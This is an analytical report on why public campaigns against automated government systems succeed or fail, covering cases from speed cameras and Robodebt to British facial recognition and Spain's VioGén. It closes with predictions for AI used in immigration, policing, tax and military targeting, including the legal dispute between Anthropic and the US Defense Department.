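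Ending ShotSpotter in Chicago could have made police responses slower or faster. Without sensors, police learn about a shooting only when someone calls, so a wounded person on an empty street may wait longer for help. But each alert takes officers away from other work, and the Inspector General's figures imply almost 100 alerts a day. *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, by the economists Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares, found that after a Chicago police district got ShotSpotter, police took about a minute longer to send officers to urgent emergency calls, and officers arrived nearly two minutes later. The delays were longest when few officers were on duty. If ending the system reversed this effect, most people who call for help would get a faster response, although police would take longer to reach the few shooting victims nobody calls about.

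### Why so few places measure the effects

Popular rollbacks have had very different results. Ontario's camera ban led drivers to go faster on streets near schools. Houston's vote against cameras barely changed the number of crashes and saved the city the cost of the cameras. When Australia ended Robodebt, the government stopped billing people for money they didn't owe and lost only revenue it had no right to collect. Public anger was a poor predictor of these results, since drivers in Houston and Ontario made much the same complaint about cameras and money.

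Most governments never find out what happens after they withdraw a system, partly because the system itself collected the data. Speed cameras count speeding drivers and ShotSpotter counts gunshots, so both counts stop when the equipment is removed. Officials also have little reason to fund another way to collect the data. A mayor who has just kept a promise to remove cameras gains nothing from a study that might find more crashes, and police who wanted to keep a system can cite a single unsolved murder instead of a study.

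Officials could learn much more by removing a system in stages. If Ontario had switched off a random half of its cameras six months before the rest, it would have had a comparison group that no later study can recreate. It could also have left the other half measuring speeds without sending tickets, which would have shown whether drivers slow down for the camera or for the fine. That matters to any city considering replacing its cameras with signs that only display a driver's speed.

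## Why some campaigns succeed and others fail

Three research teams have compared campaigns against automated systems, but none of them can say how often such campaigns succeed. All three relied on public sources, so they mostly found disputes that had already attracted attention. Their work still helps explain how campaigns unfold and what hinders them.

### Three comparative studies

Redden and colleagues spent most of 2020 looking for government systems that agencies had paused or cancelled in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. They asked experts for examples and searched news reports and official documents. They found 61 cases, then studied 12 of them in depth and interviewed 23 people.

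Each case is counted under every factor that seemed to influence the decision, so the categories overlap. Officials' doubts about effectiveness appeared in 31 cases, civil society criticism or protest in 26, critical media investigations in 24 and legal action in 19. Legal action here includes bans passed by city councils, which account for nine of the 19 cases. Officials' own concerns about privacy, fairness or bias appeared in only 13.

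Johnson and colleagues traced 40 campaigns, 24 of which ended with an owner abandoning the algorithm. They describe six phases, which can repeat or happen out of order:

1. Discovery: people learn that the system exists or does harm.
2. Diagnosis: critics investigate how it works.
3. Dissemination: they publicise what they found.
4. Dialogue: the owner responds, or refuses to.
5. Decision: the owner, a court or a legislature keeps, repairs or ends the system.
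6. Death: the owner winds it down, and people may seek redress.

The phases can differ greatly in length. Oregon's child welfare agency had been piloting a tool for four years to predict maltreatment when the Associated Press published a critical story. A US senator asked about racial bias, and within two weeks of the story the agency decided to stop using the tool.

The phases describe a campaign but don't explain its result, since a campaign can go through the first five and still end with a repair. 24 out of 40 isn't a success rate, because the researchers chose cases that covered many fields and had enough documentation, and they stopped when new cases no longer added themes.

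Pi and colleagues used a similar method to study 43 disputes and identified five factors that shaped the outcomes: how clearly people could trace a harm to someone, how broad and visible the coalition was, what the institution would lose by stopping, whether anyone could enforce a change, and how challengers framed the problem. They argue that strength in one factor can't make up for weakness in another. A large coalition, for example, achieves little if the institution has no acceptable alternative. The team took many of its candidate cases from Johnson and colleagues, so agreement between the two studies isn't independent confirmation.

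### How institutions resist

Pi and colleagues also sorted institutions' responses into six tactics.

| Tactic | Example |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, said employers made the hiring decisions |
| Deny or play down harm | Arkansas officials stressed that some people had gained care hours, when nearly half had lost many |
| Restrict challenges | São Paulo argued that Brazil's data protection law didn't cover facial recognition on its metro |
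| Defend the algorithm | Detroit's police chief blamed a false accusation on poor investigative work, not on the software |
| Withhold information | Idaho called its care budget formula a trade secret |
| Concede a little, or delay | Idaho still hadn't fully carried out its 2017 settlement by 2026 |

Some of these arguments may be true. Detroit's officers, for example, could have investigated the match properly, whatever the software suggested. Others failed when tested, as Workday's did in court. But challengers can spend months defeating even a bad argument, while the institution can usually keep using the system.

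Small concessions can be especially effective against individuals, as Centrelink showed when it wiped out almost all of Deanna Amato's debt after she sued.

### What a list of cancellations can't show

Redden and colleagues found protest or criticism in 43 percent of the cancelled systems they studied. Because they didn't study systems that survived, the figure is subject to selection bias and doesn't show whether protest causes cancellation.

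Suppose governments ran 1,000 systems and cancelled 61, of which 26 had drawn protest. To estimate the effect of protest on cancellation, we would also need to know how many of the other 939 had drawn protest.

| Surviving systems that drew protest | Share cancelled, with protest | Share cancelled, without protest |
|---|---|---|
| 400 of 939 | 26 of 426 (6%) | 35 of 574 (6%) |
| 50 of 939 | 26 of 76 (34%) | 35 of 924 (4%) |

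The 61 cases are consistent with both rows. Protest makes no difference in the first row, but in the second, systems that drew protest are nine times as likely to end as those that didn't.

Another bias is that researchers tend to miss agencies that quietly drop useless tools, because they often learn of cancellations from journalists or campaigners. Official explanations are also unreliable, because it is easier for politicians to say a tool didn't work than to admit they were afraid of losing votes.

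A better comparison would include campaigns that failed. Live facial recognition in Britain, a Spanish risk score for domestic violence and a Jordanian system for allocating aid are all still in use despite serious criticism.

### Live facial recognition in Britain

British police stopped using live facial recognition for nearly two years after Ed Bridges won his case in 2020, according to *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026). They then used it far more than before, scanning 4.7 million faces in 2024 and 8.6 million in 2025.

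In April 2026, the High Court rejected a challenge to the facial recognition policy of London's Metropolitan Police. One claimant, Shaun Thompson, is a community worker whom officers stopped after the software matched him to a picture of his brother. The other, Silkie Carlo, runs the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch. They argued that the policy gave officers too much freedom to choose where to use the cameras and whom to look for.

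The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) explains that the policy allows only three uses: at crime hotspots, to protect major events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. The judges thought these limits, together with rules on watchlists and senior approval, fixed the faults the appeal judges had found in *Bridges*. The earlier victory therefore helped police write a policy that could survive a challenge.

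The claim was also narrow, since Thompson and Carlo didn't argue that the technology was unlawful in principle or that the policy was disproportionate. Page (2026) notes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this left significant questions unanswered. Thompson and Carlo planned to appeal, according to Starkey (2026) in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*.

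Campaigners have had more success getting the technology regulated. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported that Big Brother Watch had urged the Metropolitan Police to stop until Parliament legislated. On 4 November 2026, the government promised a law. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says that a new watchdog will be able to seek a court injunction against forces that break the rules, and that police will have to use independently tested software. It also mentions £11 million to triple the number of facial recognition vans.

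The planned law on facial recognition doesn't exist yet. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) but asked what powers and resources the watchdog would have. Meanwhile, police are expanding their use of the technology. Three days after Webster's statement, Big Brother Watch (2026) objected to a trial of handheld scanners by 100 London officers.

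Britain's facial recognition system is hard to campaign against because it has little noticeable effect on most people. Anyone whose face doesn't match just keeps walking. Essex police scanned 2.2 million faces in two years and made 117 arrests, or about one for every 19,000 scans, according to figures in Statewatch's *England* (2026). Critics can argue that this is too few arrests to justify so much surveillance, but the police can describe each arrest to the public.

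The police also benefit from weak evidence about what the cameras achieve. The Home Office cites a 10.5 percent fall in crime during a trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London. Wilding examined an earlier police claim about one Croydon ward and found that crime had risen in an area right beside some of the cameras and in three of the six neighbouring wards. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the cameras. Wilding also asked six other forces for cost-effectiveness assessments, and none had made one.

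### Spain's risk score for domestic violence

Spain's interior ministry launched VioGén in 2007 to estimate whether a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. A high score may get her regular patrols, access to a shelter and monitoring of the abuser, while a low score gets her less protection. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reported that officers can overrule the software but accept its score about 95 percent of the time.

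From 2018, the auditing group Eticas repeatedly offered to examine VioGén confidentially and for free. The ministry welcomed the idea but did nothing, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Eticas then audited the system from outside, partly by interviewing women it had assessed. elDiario.es' *Victims denounce failures in VioGén, the algorithm against gender violence* (2022) reported that Eticas criticised the system's lack of transparency, rigid questions and underestimation of psychological violence.

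Some women were killed after receiving low scores. The ministry says that about 0.03 percent of 814,000 reported victims, or roughly 240 women, had been killed after an assessment, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. The ministry argued that killings are too rare to predict accurately and that VioGén had helped to reduce violence.

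The ministry revised the system in January 2025. The new version drops the "no risk" category and requires more detail about each victim, according to Spain in English (2025). The ministry called this a scheduled update.

Many of VioGén's critics wanted it to work better, and by that measure their campaign partly succeeded. The president of Somos Más, a victims' rights group, welcomed the changes. Victoria Rosell, a judge who had led the government's work on gender violence, wanted the system to use health and education records as well, which would make it more intrusive. Without VioGén, police would still have to divide their time among more than 100,000 active cases, and few of its critics would trust officers to do that unaided.

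### Jordan's ranking of poor families

Takaful, which Jordan launched in 2019 with World Bank support, pays poor families roughly $56 to $192 a month, according to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice (2024). It screens out families that don't meet basic conditions, then ranks the rest by estimated economic vulnerability to decide who gets paid. Johnson and colleagues note that officials refuse to publish the indicators behind the ranking, so a rejected family can't easily tell whether the system made a mistake.

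Human Rights Watch investigated Jordan's programme and found that it deprived people of their right to social security. AP's *Rights group* (2023) reports that the formula can wrongly exclude people such as the owners of modest businesses. Human Rights Watch wanted Jordan to replace this kind of targeting with universal support at key moments in people's lives.

According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Jordan*, the World Bank replied that Takaful was among the country's most redistributive and cost-effective anti-poverty programmes, and that the Bank was helping to refine the algorithm. Universal support would mean paying many more people or paying each of them less, so the critics were asking for a different welfare system, which is much harder to win than getting one formula scrapped.

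The system is also getting harder to remove. Johnson and colleagues found that systems are harder to abandon when other processes depend on them, and the government approved a plan in 2024 to use the programme's registry for five more services, including health insurance and energy support (World Bank, *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program*, 2024).

### Eleven cases compared

The table compares six systems that authorities ended or barred with five that they kept. A decision-maker counts as within reach if opponents could take the question to voters or officials who didn't depend on the system. An exit point is the end of a contract, a vote, or a legal flaw that affects the whole system. An alternative is workable if the authority could adopt it without great expense or disruption.

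| Case | Visible harm | Broad exposure | Decision-maker within reach | Exit point | Workable alternative | Cross-party coalition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pflugerville plate readers | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ended |
| Houston red-light cameras | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Ended |
| Ontario speed cameras | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Banned |
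| Robodebt | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Ended, with refunds |
| SyRI | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Ended |
| San Francisco lethal robots | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Barred |
| Kyle plate readers | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| French speed cameras | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Unclear | Rebuilt |
| British live facial recognition | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | Unclear | Expanding |
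| VioGén | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Revised |
| Takaful | Partly | No | No | No | No | Unclear | Extended |

Neither visible harm nor broad public exposure distinguishes successful campaigns from failed ones. Spain kept VioGén, its system for assessing domestic violence risk, even after women it had rated as low risk died. San Francisco barred police from using robots to kill before the city's robots had hurt anyone. Most French drivers pass speed cameras, yet France has kept them.

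The clearest difference is that all six successful campaigns had an exit point, compared with only one of the five others. The successful campaigns also more often had an alternative to the technology. Pi and colleagues give an example from 2020, when British students protested against exam grades that an algorithm had adjusted. The government had teachers' assessments to fall back on and switched to them the same year.

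An exit point isn't enough for a campaign to succeed, because opponents still have to persuade the people voting. Pflugerville and Kyle have the same entries in every column of the table, and Texas politicians of both parties opposed the cameras, but only Pflugerville's council gave them up. Officials voting under California's local approval laws almost always voted yes.

Exit points are also easier to recognise in hindsight. Robodebt's legal flaw looks obvious now, but someone comparing these systems in 2017 might have written "No" in that column. A fairer test would be to score current disputes and check the results later. Mesa, Arizona, for example, will probably vote on its traffic cameras in November 2027.

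### Protest, cost, malfunction and elite interest

The size of a protest explains very little about whether it succeeds. France rebuilt its speed cameras after mass vandalism, while 14 speakers at a hearing were enough to end a license plate reader contract in Davidson County, North Carolina. Protest seems to work best on officials who can easily stop a system and already have doubts about it.

Lost revenue matters more, but mainly to the government that would lose it. This helps explain why Ontario banned its cities' cameras while France protected its own revenue. Houston is an exception, because the city gave up its cameras even though it needed the money from fines.

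Agencies often respond to a malfunctioning system by repairing it. Amsterdam dropped its welfare model after a failed pilot, but it still had its caseworkers and hadn't come to depend on the model. Spain and Jordan had been running their systems for years and chose to adjust them. Doubts about effectiveness were the most common factor in the cancellations Redden and colleagues studied, but agencies that kept their systems may have had similar doubts.

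A more cynical explanation is that systems end when powerful people stop wanting them. This fits Ontario, where the premier led the campaign, and Britain, where the home secretary calls facial recognition the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching. Houston is again the best counterexample, because its voters defeated the police, the supplier and most of the council. The explanation is also hard to disprove, because after any reversal someone can point to a politician who gained.

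The explanation that fits most of these cases is that campaigns succeed when somebody has to make a decision about the system and stopping it would cause that person less trouble than continuing. Protest, malfunction and bad publicity can all make continuing harder, but they have less effect when a minister can leave the system running without making any decision.

### Whether systems aimed at poor people and migrants last longer

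Systems aimed at poor people or migrants can be expected to last longer than those that affect most drivers, because drivers are numerous and many of them vote. Benefit claimants are fewer and have less money for lawyers, and many migrants can't vote. Redden and colleagues add that poor people may be subject to several automated systems at once, while wealthier people encounter none. They also note that Robodebt and Michigan's fraud system continued for years despite critical reviews and press coverage.

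But among the systems that ended, those used in welfare lasted about as long as those used on roads. Michigan's automated fraud findings lasted just under two years, Robodebt about four and SyRI more than five. Arizona's highway cameras also lasted just under two years, Houston's red-light cameras about five, and Ontario's speed cameras and Pflugerville's plate readers about six. These are only a handful of cases, and they exclude every system still running, so they can't show whether welfare systems are more likely to survive indefinitely.

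Johnson and colleagues also found that consumer products were dropped faster than systems that organisations used on people who might not know about them. This is partly because consumers can see a bad chatbot and stop using it. A company can also switch off a chatbot quickly, whereas a state that drops a benefits formula immediately needs another way to set benefits.

In these cases, poor people had a harder time ending the systems aimed at them. Idaho's claimants needed lawyers and experts to defeat the care budget formula, whereas opponents of Houston's cameras could collect signatures from almost any adult in the city. Poor people also suffered greater harm in the meantime, since the average robodebt was many times larger than a camera fine.

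There is less evidence on migrants. Only three of the 61 cancelled systems concerned immigration, and one concerned border control. This could mean that such systems are rarely cancelled, that governments had few of them in 2020, or that researchers had trouble finding them. Britain is now extending live facial recognition to immigration enforcement. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) quotes a warning from the3million, a campaign group, that errors in official records could cause the system to flag people wrongly.

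Migrants in the United States have had more success against license plate readers, because those cameras record everyone. Several places ended their contracts over federal agents' access to the data, and residents who had nothing to fear from immigration officers wanted the cameras removed for their own reasons. Migrants are less likely to find such allies against a system that scores only visa applicants.

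## What the record predicts for AI systems given coercive authority

Most of the systems that publics have rolled back were cameras, databases or fixed rules. By late 2026, governments were using AI for more serious decisions, such as whom to detain and whom to bomb. The older cases are a reasonable guide to the AI systems that city councils buy, but a much worse guide to those that national agencies and armed forces control.

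### Where AI has authority now

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that US immigration officers use to identify people they stop. An officer photographs someone's face, and the app searches government databases for a name, a nationality and any deportation order. Representative Bennie Thompson, a senior Democrat, told 404 Media in 2025 that immigration officials had called a match "definitive" and said an officer could disregard a birth certificate showing that the person was American. Officially the app only identifies people, but an officer who disregards the certificate is using the app to decide whether someone is a citizen. Illinois and Chicago said in a January 2026 lawsuit that officers had used it more than 100,000 times. If 1 percent of those results were wrong, there would be more than 1,000 errors. According to Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech*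 (2026), ICE wants to give its face recognition tool to thousands of police officers.

Police drones are more physically active but leave more decisions to people. In programmes like the one Chula Vista, California, started in 2018, a drone launches in response to a call for help and sends back video before officers arrive. Newer models fly themselves to the address while a pilot supervises, sometimes from miles away. American police drones are rarely armed, although North Dakota has allowed them to carry less-lethal weapons since 2015.

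In tax and benefits, AI mostly recommends whom to investigate. The US Internal Revenue Service has used machine learning since 2023 to help choose large partnerships to audit, and Britain's welfare department uses it to flag suspicious requests for advance payments. Staff make the decisions that follow.

Militaries use AI to identify and recommend targets, and accounts differ on how much people decide. Israel's Lavender system scored residents of Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. In 2024, +972 Magazine reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people, that officers spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike, and that the army knew that roughly 10 percent were marked wrongly. At those rates, one officer could review the list in about five working weeks, and some 3,700 people on it would not be militants. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and called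 the tool a database for cross-checking intelligence.

The US military has used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in various operations since 2024, according to an April 2026 order by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military says humans make the final decisions.

| Use | Identifies | Recommends | Decides | Acts |
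|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face identification by immigration officers | Yes | No | Only if officers treat a match as final | No |
| Police drones | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | Flies, but rarely uses force |
| Case selection in tax and benefits | No, the agency has the name | Yes | Officially no | No |
| Military targeting | Yes | Yes | Officially no | Some drones steer themselves to a target a person chose |

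An official assurance that the machine doesn't make the decision offers little comfort if people rarely overrule it. Spanish police, for example, accept 95 percent of VioGén's scores. *From Democracies to Autocracies*, which compares six systems including Lavender, found that human oversight can become meaningless when users don't carry out the required checks.

### How the four uses compare with past cases

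The next table applies the six conditions from the earlier comparison. The entries are rough judgments.

| Condition | Face identification | Police drones | Tax and benefit selection | Military targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Yes | Partly | Partly | Mostly abroad |
| Broad exposure | No | Yes | Tax only | No |
| Decision-maker within reach | No | Yes | No | No |
| Exit point | Possibly, in court | Yes | Possibly, in court | No |
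| Workable alternative | Yes | Yes | Yes, but shrinking | Yes, but slower |
| Cross-party coalition | No | Possible | Unclear | No |
| Main routes open | Lawsuits, Congress | Contracts, council votes, records requests | Appeals, class actions, audits | Congress, leaks, supplier refusal |

Police drones seem most comparable to license plate readers. Some of the same companies supply both, councils pay for both, and California's approval law already covers drones.

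Courts can restrict face identification more narrowly. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit proceed against a detective who had allegedly relied on a face recognition match alone to arrest him for check fraud. Osorio had shown that he wasn't at the bank. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reported.

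That principle would make it hard for ICE to treat a match as definitive. But Osorio is suing a local detective, and the Supreme Court has made it much harder to win damages from individual federal officers for violating the Constitution. The police department's written policy already said that a match was only a lead, but it didn't prevent the arrest.

### Reasons to expect more reversals

Governments mostly rent AI models, as cities rent plate readers, and can stop using them fairly quickly. In March 2026 the US Defense Department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, though it had been using the company's Claude model for about two years. The order suggests that even a military can drop a model it relies on if its leaders want to. The department issued it because Anthropic wanted limits on how the military used Claude, so it was hardly a victory for opponents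 of military AI.

People worried about AI can also organise. Pi and colleagues note that local activists blocked data centres in Indiana and Missouri. Data centres need local permission, so opponents can object at a specific local meeting, but there is no such meeting for an immigration app. Pandey and Saxena report that some jurisdictions have responded to resistance to AI infrastructure by moving to override local review.

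ICE's plan to share its face identification tool with local police could make the technology easier to oppose. If thousands of local officers used it, many more people would encounter it, and city councils could forbid their own police to take part. Federal searches made license plate readers a local issue in much the same way.

AI systems could also leave useful records, because software can log every request. The military version of Claude records a risk score for each prompt. But Anthropic can't see the scores, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and neither can the public. Only the military holds these records, whereas thousands of agencies held copies of Flock's logs.

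### Reasons to expect fewer

Secrecy is the most immediate obstacle. In Pflugerville, one resident's records request was enough. But *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept had to sue for the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It received more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, and was still waiting for most of the contracts covering classified networks.

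Police can also hide an AI system behind an ordinary encounter. On the blog Techdirt, Cushing discusses 404 Media's finding that secretive Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass tips to local police, who then stop drivers not suspected of any particular crime. A driver who thinks she was stopped for a broken tail light has no reason to ask about an algorithm. Lawsuits sometimes bring such connections to light, but someone has to suspect enough to sue. Kimery (2026) reports in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* that court records in Maine showed how ICE's data on a person can reach border officers.

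National control makes these systems harder to reverse even when people know about them. Campaigners against plate readers can win one city at a time, but opponents of a military system have to persuade a defence ministry or a legislature. *From Democracies to Autocracies* found that formal oversight often doesn't reach centralised security and military systems. The EU's AI Act limits police use of AI but exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

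General-purpose models are harder to roll back than speed cameras. A speed camera does one job, so a city can remove it without losing anything else. The Pentagon's 2025 AI contracts covered logistics and intelligence as well as combat, so removing a model because of its role in targeting would disrupt all its other uses. Opponents could instead seek a ban on targeting alone, but outsiders would struggle to check whether the military was complying. Even Anthropic could not directly see how the Defense Department used Claude.

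Complaints about errors have ended more systems than any other objection, and better accuracy will also weaken them. In US government tests, the best face recognition software now makes very few mistakes with good photographs, though pictures taken on a dark street are harder. When officers scan large crowds in which few people are wanted, even a low error rate will still produce false accusations, but an agency that can show its tool is more accurate than its staff will have a good answer to complaints about errors. Objections to the power itself have rarely persuaded officials who already had a tool they liked.

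Finally, the people who used to do the work may be gone. Amsterdam could abandon its welfare model because it still had caseworkers. The IRS shrank from about 102,000 employees to fewer than 76,000 in the first half of 2025, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that AI would help maintain tax collection. That August, Nextgov reported that the administration hoped AI could make up for staff losses across the federal government. If a court rejected the new method, an agency in this position would have to hire and train people before it could return to the old one, and a judge might give it years to do so.

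### When suppliers and their staff refuse

In the best-known refusal, about 4,000 Google staff signed a letter in 2018 against Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. The Pentagon continued the programme without Google, and Palantir became a leading supplier, with a Maven contract worth up to $1.3 billion by 2025. Google dropped its promise in February 2025.

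Google's staff protested again in 2026 and lost. Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes trying to stop a new Pentagon deal from inside the company. By his account, senior managers insisted that Google wouldn't give in, and it then quietly signed. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Google announced the classified contract in April, and that one engineer stopped work the next day and resigned in October. A director had already left over the company's military contracts, according to *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026). Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) relays a BBC report that several more had resigned or were about to.

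Google could easily settle the first protest by letting a single contract expire. By 2026 military work was a larger business, and the government had just shown what it might do to a company that refused.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an ethics board of outside experts. In 2022 the board voted 8–4 against even a limited police trial of a drone armed with a Taser. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, the company's chief executive announced plans to put such drones in schools. Nine of the 12 board members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The board could only advise, so its members had more influence by resigning than by voting. In 2019 Axon had taken the board's advice not to put face recognition on body cameras, but in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that use face recognition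 to detect about 7,000 people on a watchlist.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but insisted on keeping its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic gave different reasons for the two limits. It said that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A better model could resolve the first problem but would make the second worse.

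On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. When it refused, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on the government. He used two laws, so the case went to two courts.

| | District court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
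|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the government, 2–1 |
| Main reason | The government had punished the company for criticising it | The company's control over how Claude behaves was a risk the law covers |
| On the supplier's access | Anthropic has no back door into deployed models | Anthropic still shapes each new version through training |

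The government's case has some substance, because an army needs to know that its software will work during an operation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the appeals judges' concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". But the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. If so, the department had good reason to choose another supplier, but much less reason to label Anthropic a danger.

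The dissenting appeals judge, Karen Henderson, warned that a replacement would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Replacements were easy to find. On 1 May the department named eight companies with agreements to provide AI on classified networks, EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports.

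On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

### Whether a company's refusal is public accountability

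Pi and colleagues use a definition of accountability in which one party must explain its conduct to another that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. A supplier's refusal provides little accountability in this sense. Anthropic could question the military, but it couldn't see how the military was using its product, and its only real sanction was to withdraw. The public also has no vote on what Anthropic, Google or Axon decides to sell.

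Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said after an early ruling that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". That is a fair objection to letting suppliers make these decisions. A company that can veto mass surveillance could also veto something most voters want, and its managers may change their minds when a large contract is available, as Google's did.

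But the government's demand for "any lawful use" doesn't amount to public consent either. Voters were never asked whether the military should use AI to monitor Americans on a large scale, and Congress wrote many of the relevant laws before this was practical. Anthropic's refusal at least made the question public, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. A company's refusal can warn the public about a use of AI, but only a law would bind every supplier and still apply after a change of management.

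### Five predictions

These predictions rest on a small and unrepresentative set of cases. The first is the least certain, because it assumes that the campaign against plate readers will spread to another technology.

1. By the end of 2028, at least 20 American cities or counties will have cancelled, rejected or declined to renew a police drone programme because of privacy, cost or distrust of the supplier. If drones spread widely and fewer than 20 places turn them down, plate readers were probably a special case.
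2. US immigration officers will still be using face recognition to identify people they stop at the end of 2028, though courts may require more evidence before an arrest. A nationwide court order or an act of Congress that ended the practice would prove this wrong.
3. The next national tax or benefits system to end with large refunds will end because it was unlawful. A government that repaid people on a similar scale because an audit found a lawful system inaccurate or biased would count against this.
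4. Neither the United States nor Israel will give up AI-assisted targeting because of public opposition before 2031. The prediction fails if either withdraws such a system after protests and doesn't replace it within a year.
5. Through 2028, refusals by AI companies will change which company supplies the US military but not what the military can do with AI. The clearest evidence against this would be a use that the Pentagon wanted and went without for a year because every capable supplier had refused.
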